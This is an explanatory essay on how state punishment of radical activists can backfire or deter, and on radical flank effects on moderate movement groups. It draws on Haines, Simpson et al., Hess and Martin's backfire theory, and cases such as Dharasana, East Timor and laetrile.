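# State repression of radical activists: when punishment backfires and what it does to the wider movement

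## Radical flanks, repression and the outcomes to keep apart

Most large protest movements contain organisations that lobby, petition and march, as well as smaller groups that block roads, damage property or demand far more. When a state arrests, prosecutes or imprisons members of the smaller groups, the public may sympathise with them, approve of the punishment or not notice it. This reaction may also help or harm the larger organisations, because they share a cause with the people being punished.

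In the study of protest, repression means state action that makes protesting harder or riskier, such as arrest, prosecution, bans and violence. The term covers lawful and deserved punishment as well as abuse, so calling a prison sentence repression does not in itself criticise it.

### Haines and the civil rights movement

In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman described revolutionary women's groups as a "radical flank" that other feminists could look respectable by comparison with. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea into a theory in the 1980s. A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than its moderate organisations. A radical flank effect is the help (positive) or harm (negative) that the flank causes to the moderates or the shared cause.

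The labels "radical" and "moderate" are relative. Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* ties them to the legitimacy that outside audiences grant to a group's aims, language and tactics. A criminal conviction can affect that legitimacy, so the public may see a group as more radical after a trial even if the group hasn't changed what it does.

Haines developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement. *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (Haines, 1988) argued that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations and advanced many of their goals, contrary to the common belief that militant black activists had hurt the moderates by provoking a white backlash. The main evidence was the organisations' income from outside donors. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, describes how Haines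 ranked seven organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical, and traced what each received between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' outside income rose from 1957, while that of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical, generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had funded the moderates because they were faced with a radical alternative.

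Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress passed both during a racial crisis, and both met demands that the moderate organisations had been making for years.

This evidence is only suggestive. About 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing, as Morgan complains, though the records for the moderate groups were better than the rest. Donations could also have risen for reasons that had little to do with the radicals, since the country was arguing over civil rights that decade.

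### The standard experiments

In historical cases, cause and effect may also be reversed. A group losing the contest for public attention may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already doing well. To avoid this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments in the United States, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. These experiments have become the standard evidence for a positive effect.

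Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers described the first group as having either radical or moderate tactics and either a radical or a moderate agenda, chosen at random. They described the second group, the moderates, the same way to everyone, so any difference in how people rated the moderates had to come from what they had read about the first group.

The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, concerned animal rights. In the radical version, one group blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Support for the moderates averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about peaceful ones. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned the climate. Its radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and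 threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates was 73.15 out of 100 with radical tactics and 69.31 without them. Stated willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event was also higher with radical tactics, at 53.13 compared with 48.88.

These gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) for support in both experiments. Radical tactics reduced support for the radicals themselves by much more. In the animal rights experiment, their support was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with peaceful ones, a loss roughly four times the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause, measured by questions about eating less meat or about climate policy, did not change in either experiment. The moderates' gains came from the radicals' tactics, and a radical agenda made little difference to them.

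Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. Next to people who throw bottles, a group that lobbies and petitions looks less extreme, so participants identify with it and support it more. The rival possibility is assimilation, or guilt by association, in which people who dislike the radicals come to dislike the moderates too. The climate experiment gave slight evidence of this. Once the researchers controlled for what participants believed other people thought of the moderates, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. The researchers concede that their design favours contrast, since participants met the two groups within minutes of each other.

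Later work makes the result look more conditional. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that moderates benefited in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 the main change was that the radicals lost support. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a radical flank helped a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. *Do Words Matter* (2026) points out that Simpson and colleagues described their activists in neutral language, which the press seldom uses for such activists.

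### From the act to the reaction

The experiments have a larger gap on the question of punishment, because they varied what activists did but left out how the state responded. Outside the laboratory, the state responds to a radical act or lets it pass. News of the response reaches the public, and people who hear of it judge whether it was fair. Some then change whom they support or what they are willing to do.

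A trial that no newspaper covers will not stir the public, although it may still frighten other activists. News coverage matters because most citizens encounter climate protests only through the media, as Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) note in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. In Britain, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted press mentions of Just Stop Oil, a climate group known for blocking roads and interrupting sporting events. Trials and sentencings drew considerable coverage, as did the protests. But only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand, so a reader could follow a case from arrest to sentence and learn very little about why the defendants had protested.

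People then judge whether the penalty is fair by comparing it with the act. Someone who remembers the act as violent will accept a heavier sentence than someone who remembers people sitting in a road. Courts usually pass sentence months or years after the act, so press accounts of it may influence this judgement more than the act itself.

### Four ways repression can change a flank effect

Repression can alter a flank effect through sympathy, through deterrence, by confirming a stigma, or by spilling over onto the moderates.

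Sympathy begins when people see a punishment as unjust or excessive. The social scientists David Hess and Brian Martin use "backfire" for cases where outrage at a repressive act, and the mobilisation it produces (participation in a movement through protest, membership, money or work), works against those who ordered the act. It is less obvious that sympathy for radicals helps moderates. If moderates gain by contrast with radicals, as Simpson and colleagues hold, a punishment that makes the radicals look better could reduce that gain, weakening a positive flank effect. If the public does not distinguish between the two, and moderates have been suffering for the radicals' conduct, sympathy should bring them some relief, softening a negative flank effect.

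Deterrence can work without any public reaction. Activists see what happened to their friends and stay at home, or the group runs out of people willing to go to prison. As the flank shrinks, so does its effect on the moderates, who benefit if the flank was hurting them and lose out if it was helping. Deterrence is hard to observe because groups stop for many reasons. Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, less than a year after a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years each. The group said it was stopping because it had won its demand for a ban on new licences. The timing is consistent with both deterrence and the group's account.

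Punishment can also reinforce activists' bad reputation. Arrest, trial and conviction give people official grounds for thinking of them as criminals. This makes devaluation easier, meaning that their public standing falls until their punishment seems acceptable. In the British press, Berglund and colleagues found the term "eco-zealots" in 1,353 articles about Just Stop Oil over two years, and "crime/legal action" was the second most common subject heading for coverage of the group, after "civil unrest". Law-breaking alone does not explain the tone, because the *Daily Mail*, which published more than half of those articles, wrote far more warmly about the people who were sawing down London's traffic-charge cameras. When a newspaper is already hostile to a group, a conviction may give it an opportunity to express contempt rather than cause that contempt. The effect of stigma on moderates again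 depends on whether the public contrasts them with the radicals or associates the two.

Spillover is the spread of laws, policing or suspicion aimed at radicals to the moderates of the same movement. A law against road-blocking applies to everyone, even if the government passed it with one small group in mind. British ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify new anti-protest laws. These laws put moderates at legal risk too, although police statistics show that the authorities used them mainly against Just Stop Oil. Suspicion can spread to moderates without any new law. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg blog post, reports that a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found many positive flank effects. The review judged a negative effect more likely once radicals turn to violence, with backlash that often reaches moderates too.

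Spillover puts moderates in an awkward position. The Austrian experiment suggests that they should distance themselves from the radicals, but a harsh sentence, or a law that threatens the moderates' own marches, gives them a reason to defend them. Moderates could condemn both the tactics and the sentence. The experiment compared moderates who rejected the radicals' actions with moderates who endorsed them, so it doesn't show how the public would respond to moderates who did both.

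One conviction may set off several of these reactions in different people, so an average can mislead. Mayrhofer and colleagues studied 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups: the moderate Fridays for Future, and Last Generation, which blocked traffic. In the weeks after coverage of Last Generation increased, comments at left-leaning outlets grew friendlier to Fridays for Future and comments at right-leaning outlets grew more hostile. The positive effects did not last. The study covered only people who write comments, an unusual group, and it followed coverage of protest, not punishment. Still, there is no reason to expect both readerships to react the same way to news of a prison sentence.

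### Five outcomes

Much of the disagreement about whether punishment or radicalism "works" comes from people measuring different things. Dasch and colleagues blame the conflicting findings on radical flanks partly on this. Five outcomes need separate treatment:

- sympathy for the punished, including the view that their sentence was too harsh;
- support for the radical group;
- support for moderate organisations;
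- support for the policy that the movement wants;
- participation, meaning what people do for the movement, or at least tell a researcher they would do.

Support for radical activists, support for moderate ones and support for their policy do not rise and fall together. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, reading the same few paragraphs of text lowered support for the radicals, raised support for the moderates and left support for the policy unchanged. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports an experiment in which extreme protests, compared with moderate ones, raised people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it, but lowered support for the disruptive activists. Those protests would have seemed a failure if only the activists' popularity had been measured.

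Changes in the law are also a separate outcome, because a government can change the law without the public changing its mind. Berglund and colleagues therefore separate public opinion from public policy. They also separate effects on a movement's demand from effects on the movement itself. A government can, for example, ban new oil licences and tighten the protest laws in the same few years.

Sympathy for punished activists is the outcome most easily mistaken for the others. Suppose protesters glue themselves to a road to stop a new runway, and a nurse misses half a shift as a result. A year later a judge sends the organiser to prison for four years. The nurse thinks this is far too long for blocking a road, and would tell a pollster so. She has become more sympathetic to the organiser, but she still thinks the protesters are selfish, still wants the runway because her parents live abroad,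 and has no intention of joining or giving money to anyone who opposes it. Her opinion of the residents' association that has been fighting the runway through the planning system hasn't changed either.

British polling is compatible with many people disliking a protest group but opposing prison for its members. Berglund and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which only 29% chose prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road and only 16% viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but these are separate totals and do not show how the two views overlapped. Conversely, a committed supporter of the runway protesters' cause may be glad to see the organiser jailed, believing that road-blocking was losing public support.

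## Hess and Martin's theory of backfire

### From moral jiu-jitsu to backfire

Writers on nonviolence noticed long ago that punishing a movement can strengthen it. Richard Gregg, an American supporter of organised labour, watched large strikes fail in the early 1920s, then spent four years in India studying Gandhi's methods. In *The Power of Nonviolence* (1934) he described "moral jiu-jitsu", named after the martial art in which a fighter uses an opponent's strength against him. Gregg argued that an attacker feels justified in using violence if the victim hits back. If the victim doesn't, he thought, the attacker is surprised, loses face in front of any onlookers and becomes more open to the victim's point of view.

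In *Theory and backfire*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Justice Ignited*, Martin objects that Gregg assumed these effects without offering direct evidence. The Gandhi scholar Thomas Weber later studied police beatings of unresisting protesters during the 1930 campaign against the British salt tax. He found no sign that the police had softened, and some had become angrier and hit harder. In Weber's view, the campaign worked mainly by winning over people who saw or heard about the beatings.

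Gene Sharp, an American researcher of nonviolence, shifted the emphasis from psychology to politics in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that activists who stay peaceful and united under attack make the attacker's violence look as bad as possible. This may win support from people who share the activists' grievance, from third parties (people outside both the movement and the authorities) and even from the attacker's own side. Sharp called the process political jiu-jitsu. Smithey and Kurtz, in *Nonviolent Strategy and Repression Management* (2018), prefer the term "the paradox of repression", which covers any case in which repression has consequences that the authorities neither expected nor wanted.

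Sharp collected many examples of political jiu-jitsu but did not explain why it so often fails to happen. Martin (2015), in *From Political Jiu-jitsu to the Backfire Dynamic*, cites the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66 as one such failure. Hundreds of thousands of civilians died without putting up armed resistance, yet there was little opposition abroad, partly because the victims were mainly communists and Western governments were pleased to see them lose.

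Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, widened Sharp's idea. They argued that backfire can follow imprisonment, censorship and lawsuits as well as violence. They also argued that the authorities manage outrage while activists try to arouse it, so similar acts may cause an uproar in one place and pass unnoticed in another.

Hess and Martin define a transformative event as a turning point that sharply raises or lowers a movement's mobilisation. A backfire can become a transformative event, but either can occur without the other. The Los Angeles police beating of the motorist Rodney King in 1991 backfired badly on the police, although King was not a protester. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster also mobilised people, but over incompetence more than injustice.

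Hess and Martin's theory is mainly about outrage and participation. They do not separately examine whether a backfire helps a movement's moderates or raises support for the policy it wants.

### The two conditions

Hess and Martin hold that repression can backfire only if an audience sees it as unjust and news of it reaches receptive audiences so large that the authorities cannot ignore their outrage. These audiences may include the people whose grievance is at stake, third parties and members of the attacking side.

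The King beating shows why publicity matters. Los Angeles police had beaten other people far more severely, with little public reaction, but this time a bystander filmed them and television stations broadcast the footage. But newspapers and television are not essential. In some of the cases Martin studied, the news spread by email, word of mouth or a movement's own leaflets. He admits that the mass media feature prominently in his book partly because well-publicised cases are the easiest to research from a distance.

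For a prosecution, injustice is usually the harder condition to meet. Martin follows the social historian Barrington Moore, who held that a punishment seems unjust when people think it undeserved, excessively severe or cruel. Ordinary law enforcement seldom seems unjust in this sense. When a court fines a car thief or orders community service, most people think justice has been done, and any complaint may be that the penalty was too light. Martin allows two exceptions, where people consider the law itself unjust or the penalty excessive. An activist's prison sentence has to fall under one of these exceptions to cause outrage.

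Protesters' own conduct affects this judgement, but Martin no longer treats nonviolence as strictly necessary for backfire. In 2010 Israeli forces killed nine protesters on a flotilla trying to break the blockade of Gaza. Some of the protesters had fought the soldiers, but the attack still did Israel great damage abroad because the soldiers' violence was so much greater. Martin adds that protesters who use violence are far easier to discredit.

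### Five tactics for reducing outrage

Hess and Martin identify five tactics that authorities use to reduce outrage, and a counter-tactic for each. Cover-up keeps people from learning about an event. Devaluation, reinterpretation and official channels make people who do learn about it less likely to think it unjust. The fifth tactic, intimidation and bribery, discourages people from acting even when they are outraged.

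Cover-up includes censorship, confiscating evidence and keeping an incident too small for the press to notice. Activists respond by exposing the incident through witnesses, photographs and video. Cover-up alone is often enough to prevent backfire, because people who have never heard of an event don't need to be persuaded that it was fair. But a criminal trial is hard to hide in a country with a free press, and a government that wants the sentence to deter others has little reason to hide it.

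Authorities devalue people, for example by calling them terrorists, criminals or a rabble, because an audience minds less what happens to someone it does not respect. Activists respond with validation, through disciplined behaviour, respectable dress and personal stories, and sometimes by putting people of high standing at the front. Martin (2026), in *When Repression Backfires*, mentions the nuns who faced troops in the Philippine protests of 1986, but warns that relying on such people reinforces the prejudice that others count for less. A radical flank starts at a disadvantage because outsiders already doubt its legitimacy.

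Reinterpretation means admitting that something happened but giving it a more favourable meaning. Martin's later work divides this into lying, minimising the harm, blaming others and framing. Framing can be sincere. A minister who describes the jailing of road-blockers as ordinary law enforcement may well believe it, and so may most of the audience. In response, activists can offer accounts from credible witnesses, explain why they think the punishment is unjust and point out who gains money or power from it.

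Official channels include courts, inquiries and expert panels. Martin thinks they dampen outrage even when they work well. They take months or years, by which time people have calmed down, and they turn a public quarrel into a technical matter for lawyers and other specialists. Many people also assume that a formal procedure must be fair. Martin advises campaigners to discredit these channels or avoid relying on them, and to keep mobilising support.

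This advice suits victims of police violence better than defendants. After a beating, a court case or inquiry is a separate step, and campaigners can choose not to trust it. In a prosecution, the court imposes the punishment and also gives the public a reason to think it fair, and the defendant has to attend. Activists can still campaign outside the courtroom. An American doctor in one of Hess and Martin's case studies toured the country giving lectures while he fought his charges.

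Martin's scepticism about courts also goes further than his evidence. In 2007 he argued that official bodies can do little against powerful wrongdoers, since otherwise elites would go to prison and unequal institutions would collapse. But he acknowledged that he had found little general theory on the subject. In his 2015 chapter he concedes that some official channels provide justice and that courts sometimes rule for protesters. An acquittal may calm people because it has removed the injustice that angered them.

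Intimidation includes threats, dismissal from work, arrests and beatings. Bribery, which Martin later calls rewards, includes promotions, money and seats on official committees. The remedy is for activists to keep going despite the risks, or for third parties beyond the authorities' reach to act. Some people who think a prison sentence is outrageous will still stay at home, so a fall in protest after a trial doesn't show that sympathy has fallen.

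### Two arguments about legitimacy

According to Hess and Martin, authorities and activists fight two "legitimation battles" at once. One is over the repression, including any cover-up or investigation that follows. The other is over whether the movement's methods are acceptable, its goals worthwhile and its factual claims true.

People can be persuaded that repression was wrong without being won over to the movement, as the example of the nurse and the runway showed. Hess and Martin found a similar split in the American campaign for laetrile, a supposed cancer drug. Its supporters largely won the argument that patients should be free to choose their treatment, but their campaign weakened when a clinical trial found that the drug had no benefit.

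Hess and Martin call factual claims a potential "Achilles' heel" for movements, because testing them takes expertise and money that the authorities can usually get more easily. This matters most for causes that depend on science or technology, as in the health and environmental movements. A harsh sentence might convince people that the state has treated an activist badly, but it isn't evidence that the activist was right about the danger.

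### The five hypotheses

Hess and Martin end with five hypotheses for others to test:

1. When repression backfires, a thorough investigation will find that the authorities used most or all of the five tactics.
2. When repression does not backfire, which they call "the usual scenario", there will be evidence of at least one of the tactics.
3. The choice of tactics depends on the setting. Cover-up and intimidation will be more prominent under highly violent repression and under totalitarian or colonial rule. Devaluation, reinterpretation and official channels will be more prominent where repression is less violent and the press relatively free.
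4. Backfire depends heavily on how far elites control the media, and is easier to generate where the media are relatively open and decentralised.
5. Repression that takes an institutional form, as opposed to brutality against peaceful protesters, is not expected to backfire unless a significant social movement is already in place or a related movement can easily be mobilised.

The fifth hypothesis matters most for prosecutions. Hess and Martin based it on the treatment of alternative cancer doctors in the United States. Early arrests outraged those doctors' supporters but few other people. The 1972 arrest of the doctor who went on the lecture tour led to a mass campaign, with initial support from members of the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation he belonged to. Later crackdowns came after the movement for alternative treatments had shrunk, and they again caused little outrage.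 The hypothesis also fits earlier research by Steven Barkan and Ruud Koopmans, which Hess and Martin cite. In that research, violence against peaceful movements could provoke outrage, while legal repression tended to dampen protest.

An existing movement is likely to help repression backfire. A film of police clubbing someone on the ground needs little explanation, but people may have to learn what the law says, what the defendant did and what sentence others receive for similar acts before they see a conviction as unjust. Martin argues that a movement can explain this through its networks and skilled speakers, and that its members are already receptive to news of injustice. If respected figures have joined, the authorities will also find it harder to devalue the cause.

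The hypothesis is harder to apply to a radical flank, whose members usually belong to a larger movement that may not want to help them. If moderates gain by keeping their distance, as in the Austrian experiment, the organisations best able to turn a prosecution into a public cause may lose the most by publicly associating with the defendants. Governments can exploit this. Hess and Martin, citing Koopmans's work on West German protest, note that authorities who have suffered a backfire may repress a movement's radical wing while accommodating its moderates. If the moderates accept this, the radicals could face prosecution without the support that the fifth hypothesis requires, even in a large movement.

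### How far the theory can be tested

Hess and Martin chose three cases in which repression backfired, briefly compared each with others in which it largely did not, and used them to generate hypotheses. They did not try to predict when backfire will occur or assemble a systematic sample of cases with and without it. They also declined to judge which tactics are most likely to succeed, saying this would take a much larger sample.

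A more basic problem with the first two hypotheses is that they are hard to prove wrong. According to one, the authorities will have used the five tactics when repression backfires, and according to the other, they will have used at least one of them when it doesn't. In principle, an investigator could disprove the one by finding a backfire in which the authorities had used only one tactic, and the other by finding a crackdown that caused no outrage although the authorities had done nothing to prevent it.

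Such cases would be rare in practice because the categories are so broad. A police statement that officers followed procedure counts as reinterpretation, and an insult from a minister counts as devaluation. The second hypothesis is almost impossible to disprove for prosecutions, because courts are official channels, so any prosecution that leaves the public unmoved already involves one of the five tactics.

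Missing evidence is another problem. Martin observes that when the tactics work, the public hears little about the event and researchers find little documentation. The best evidence of the tactics therefore comes from cases in which they at least partly failed. This fairly explains why the research is difficult, but a defender of the theory can also interpret missing evidence as a sign of a successful cover-up.

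Both hypotheses could be true without the tactics reducing outrage. Hess and Martin expect authorities to use more tactics when they begin to lose control of an incident, so someone who only counted tactics might find that the cases with the greatest outrage had the most tactics, and wrongly conclude that the tactics caused it. A better test would be to compare similar punishments with and without a particular tactic, or to describe the same punishment to different people, giving only some of them the official justification.

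When Hess and Martin speak of authorities "inhibiting" outrage, they assume that people would be outraged if the authorities did nothing. This is plausible for a massacre, but much less so for a short prison sentence for blocking a motorway, since some people will have considered the facts and decided that the sentence was right. Hess and Martin accept that audiences differ and that some people approve even of atrocities, but their framework offers no way to distinguish a public that has been talked out of its outrage from one that never felt any.

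The other three hypotheses are easier to test. Researchers could code tactics across different kinds of government, or compare reactions to similar events under open and controlled media. To test the fifth, they could select prosecutions without looking at what followed, measure each movement's size and organisation before the arrests, and then track protests, membership and donations. The order matters because Hess and Martin do not define a "significant" movement or one that can be "easily mobilised". Researchers who looked only afterwards could describe any movement that had responded as easy to mobilise.

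Outrage may also not be what drives people to act. *Backlash* (Ritter, Sun and Tyson, 2025), a draft review of 91 articles, mostly from political science journals, places Hess and Martin among the scholars who attribute mobilisation after repression to emotion. Others argue that repression can make organising easier, for example when prisoners build networks, or that it teaches people what their government is willing to do. Most of the articles assert one of these explanations without testing it. Researchers may know that approval of the government fell, but they have seldom measured anger. A rise in protest after a trial is consistent with all three explanations.

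In the same review, about 60% of the 58 articles about protest and other dissent reported that repression increased it, and about 26% reported that repression deterred it. About 58% of the 33 articles about public opinion found that repression reduced support for the government. These are shares of articles, not of repressive acts, so they don't contradict the claim that repression usually does not backfire. The review selected articles that discussed a political response to repression, and scholars rarely write about arrests that attract no attention. In a 2026 chapter for a handbook of political control edited by Jennifer Earl and Jessica Maves Braithwaite, Martin still maintains that most violence against peaceful protesters does not backfire on the attackers.

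### Later work and the management of repression

Martin has since applied the theory far beyond social movements. In *Justice Ignited*, backfire can follow almost any act by a powerful person or group that others see as unjust, including the dismissal of a whistleblower. Reis and Martin added psychology to the theory in *Psychological dynamics of outrage against injustice*. Martin's 2015 chapter separates backfire as an outcome, in which repression ends up helping its targets, from backfire as a process, the contest between tactics and counter-tactics. The distinction is useful because the contest can take place without the outcome, as when activists expose, explain and campaign against a judge's sentence but the public still supports it.

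Lee Smithey and Lester Kurtz pay more attention to what activists can do beforehand, which they call repression management. This includes training people to cope with fear, avoiding repression for a time, and planning protests so that any harsh response contrasts sharply with the protesters' behaviour. They also point out that for punishment to backfire, bystanders have to identify with the people being punished. Small, secretive groups may be harder for the police to disrupt, but they can look shadowy to the public, which makes sympathy less likely.

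Authorities also learn, and Smithey and Kurtz use the term "smart repression" for methods designed to demobilise a movement without causing a backfire. They arrange repression along a scale that runs from open violence through less lethal weapons, intimidation and stigma to a state in which dissidents censor themselves. They place arrests at the violent end, among the acts most likely to arouse moral outrage, whereas Hess and Martin treat institutional repression as unlikely to backfire without help from a movement. Whether an arrest is likely to backfire depends on how the police carry it out. Dragging a peaceful person away in front of cameras is likely to provoke more outrage than sending a court summons by post, even though both may lead to the same conviction.

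If punishment can help a movement, activists may be tempted to seek it. Smithey and Kurtz, in *Rethinking Repression*, the closing chapter of their 2018 book, admit that preparing for repression is hard to distinguish clearly from provoking it. George Lakey, an American activist and trainer who contributed to the book, has long warned that provocation can alienate the public and brutalise both police and demonstrators. He thinks organisers should never depend on a violent response to make their point. The protest group Women of Zimbabwe Arise accepted the risk of arrest and sometimes sought it, but tried not to incite violence. After every city block, its marchers sat down and recited their commitment to nonviolence before going on.

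## Historical cases of punishment that backfired and punishment that did not

Hess and Martin compared three cases of repression that backfired with cases that drew less reaction. The three were police beatings in colonial India, a massacre in East Timor and the arrest of a doctor in California. None of them clearly involved a state singling out a radical flank while moderates looked on, so they are better evidence about participation than about flank effects. Research on the American South and on a British animal rights campaign more directly addresses how courts and prison sentences affect a movement.

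### Dharasana and Kenya

In 1930 the British rulers of India taxed salt and had a monopoly on making it. Gandhi marched to the sea for 24 days, giving talks and asking village officials to resign, and then broke the law by making salt. The viceroy, Lord Irwin, was reluctant to arrest him. In a letter to his father, Irwin worried that an arrest would offend many people who disagreed with Gandhi's policy but considered him a great religious leader.

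The British arrested Gandhi before the campaign moved on to raiding saltworks, so other activists led the raids. At Dharasana, columns of volunteers walked silently towards the fence while Indian police under British command hit them with steel-tipped clubs. The journalist Webb Miller reported that none of the marchers raised an arm against the blows. Stretcher-bearers carried off men with fractured skulls and broken shoulders, and the confrontation went on for days.

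Officials tried to stop Miller's reports from leaving India, and sent one of his cables only after he threatened to fly to Persia and file the story there. They also denied any brutality and accused the injured of faking. Miller's story still appeared in 1,350 newspapers, and Gandhi's supporters in the United States printed more than 250,000 copies of it.

The authorities jailed more than 60,000 Indians for civil disobedience during the salt campaign, according to the official count. This is a rough measure of participation, but it combines the effects of the march, the arrests and the beatings, so it doesn't show how many people joined because of Dharasana. Hess and Martin also describe a swing in British and American opinion, but acknowledge that there were no polls then to measure it. Policy changed more slowly. A London conference brought the nationalists no tangible gains, and India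 became independent only in 1947.

Two decades later, in Kenya, the British put down the Mau Mau rebellion among the Kikuyu people with far greater violence. They detained tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, usually without trial, tortured many of them, executed more than 1,000 and killed tens of thousands. The British public showed relatively little concern.

For Hess and Martin, a key difference is that the Mau Mau also used brutal methods. British violence greatly exceeded theirs, but officials could portray them as savages in a way that had not worked against Gandhi's volunteers. The British were also better at hiding what they did in Kenya, where they destroyed records on a large scale. Kenya differed from Dharasana in both the rebels' violence and the secrecy, so comparing the two cases can't show which did more to prevent outrage.

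### Filmed and unfilmed massacres in East Timor

The East Timorese cases are a closer comparison, because the same army carried out all the massacres under the same occupation. Indonesia invaded the territory in December 1975, and war and starvation killed perhaps a third of its 700,000 people. Some of the massacres in those years were worse than the one at Dili in 1991 but had little impact abroad. No Westerners were there to describe them, and nobody filmed them. The Indonesian government faced so little pressure that it did not try to justify them.

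In the late 1980s the independence movement Fretilin shifted from guerrilla war to peaceful protest in the towns, especially during visits by foreign dignitaries, and kept its weapons for defence. On 12 November 1991 thousands of people in Dili joined the funeral procession of Sebastião Gomes, a young man killed in a confrontation two weeks earlier. When they entered the Santa Cruz cemetery, Indonesian troops opened fire without warning.

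Officials first gave the death toll as 19 and later as 50. An independent investigation put it at 271, with another 250 people missing. Several Western journalists had seen the shooting, and soldiers had beaten some of them. The British filmmaker Max Stahl had filmed the shooting. Customs officers in Australia knew he was coming and searched him carefully when he landed, but he had already given the tapes to someone travelling by another route.

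Television stations around the world showed the film. In the United States, activists founded the East Timor Action Network, and Congress cut off funding for a military assistance programme that the administration had wanted to double. Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands suspended aid to Indonesia. These outcomes concern participation in the solidarity movement abroad and changes in foreign governments' policy. Independence took longer and also depended on the mass protests that forced Indonesia's president, Suharto, from office in 1998. In the referendum that followed, nearly 80% voted for independence.

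The camera and Fretilin's change of strategy both mattered, since film of a gun battle would have been much less damaging to Indonesia. Some officials claimed that armed protesters had caused the shooting, but the video discredited that claim.

Indonesian courts also gave some of the protesters long prison sentences, while only a few soldiers went to prison. Hess and Martin report no separate outcry over the sentencing and attribute the outrage abroad to the shooting.

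### John Richardson and the laetrile movement

The third case concerns laetrile, a substance found in apricot kernels that its supporters called vitamin B17 and believed could treat cancer. This case is the most relevant to prosecutions because it began with an arrest in a democracy and involved little violence.

American authorities had been acting against laetrile's suppliers for years. They arrested one doctor, Arthur Harris, in 1956 and another, Maurice Kowan, in 1967. In 1965 Ernst Krebs Sr., a leading laetrile researcher, faced criminal charges for distributing it in violation of a court order. Nobody covered up these cases, and most of the press and public accepted that the state was protecting patients from quacks.

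The California doctor John Richardson was arrested in 1972 for much the same conduct. But he was an outspoken member of the John Birch Society, and neither he nor his friends there were inclined to back down. He fought the charges in court and on a national lecture tour, and his supporters set up the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy to defend him. Federal agents arrested several of the committee's leaders in 1975, but it kept growing, and by 1977 it had 30,000 members in 500 chapters.

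Richardson's argument for the freedom to choose a treatment helped the campaign spread beyond the right, because people could support that freedom without knowing whether the treatment worked. Hippies and supporters of the left-leaning presidential candidate George McGovern joined in, as did more than 1,000 physicians. Some patients believed they would die without laetrile, so they saw the arrest of a doctor who supplied it as a threat to their lives, which gave them a more direct stake than supporters have in most prosecutions.

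The campaign clearly succeeded in changing policy as well as in participation. By 1978 seventeen states had legalised or decriminalised laetrile and protected doctors who prescribed experimental treatments. However, Hess and Martin give no polling on what the wider public thought of Richardson or his treatment.

It is less certain how much of this the arrest caused. The membership figure dates from five years later, after a long lecture tour and several more arrests. Much of the account of the arrest's importance also comes from Michael Culbert, a journalist who later became a patient advocate. Still, the earlier arrests are a useful comparison because they involved the same drug and produced no mass movement.

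The criminal trials could not settle the dispute, because the doctors' defence depended on the claim that laetrile was safe and effective. Medical researchers eventually tested it in clinical trials, and so conceded to its supporters that a substance the profession had dismissed as a hoax was worth testing. The results were negative. Supporters complained that the researchers had not tested real laetrile, but most people had no way of judging this, and the researchers dominated the press coverage. Ralph Moss, a leader of the movement for alternative cancer treatments, later wrote that laetrile's "demise as a national phenomenon was as rapid as its ascent".

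Hess and Martin class the clinical trials of laetrile as an official channel, the most effective of the tactics used to contain the backfire, and call them a negative transformative event. This is an odd way to describe a fair test of a drug. The trials ended the campaign largely because they answered the question it depended on. Researchers could test laetrile within a few years, but not every factual claim a movement makes can be tested that quickly.

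Two later crackdowns had different results. In July 1985 the authorities raided the offices of two well-known alternative cancer doctors, Stanislaw Burzynski in Texas and Lawrence Burton in the Bahamas. Patients and campaigners quickly protested, and Congressman Guy Molinari held public hearings. Congress then ordered an official investigation, including a test of Burton's treatment. The campaigners had wanted an inquiry but came to see this one as biased, and Burton refused a test he thought he was bound to fail. The dispute led Congress to fund a research programme that became the National Center for Complementary and Alternative Medicine, which gave the movement a lasting place in mainstream medicine.

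The crackdowns of 1999 to 2001 caused no significant outrage. American regulators acted against retailers of shark cartilage, a supplement with about 25,000 users and sales of $50–60 million a year. In 2001 the American and Mexican governments raided and closed some cancer clinics in Tijuana. Hess and Martin consider this repression as severe as that of the laetrile years, and think the main difference was that the movement no longer had a mass membership to mobilise.

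The regulators may also have been more careful. Moss noted that they had targeted only one Tijuana clinic a year, perhaps to reduce the risk of backfire. And a retailer or a clinic in Mexico makes a weaker figurehead than an American doctor who wants to fight. Even so, the timing fits Hess and Martin's fifth hypothesis, that institutional repression backfires only where a movement is ready to respond. But they based the hypothesis on these same cases, so the fit is not an independent test.

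### Southern courts and the civil rights movement

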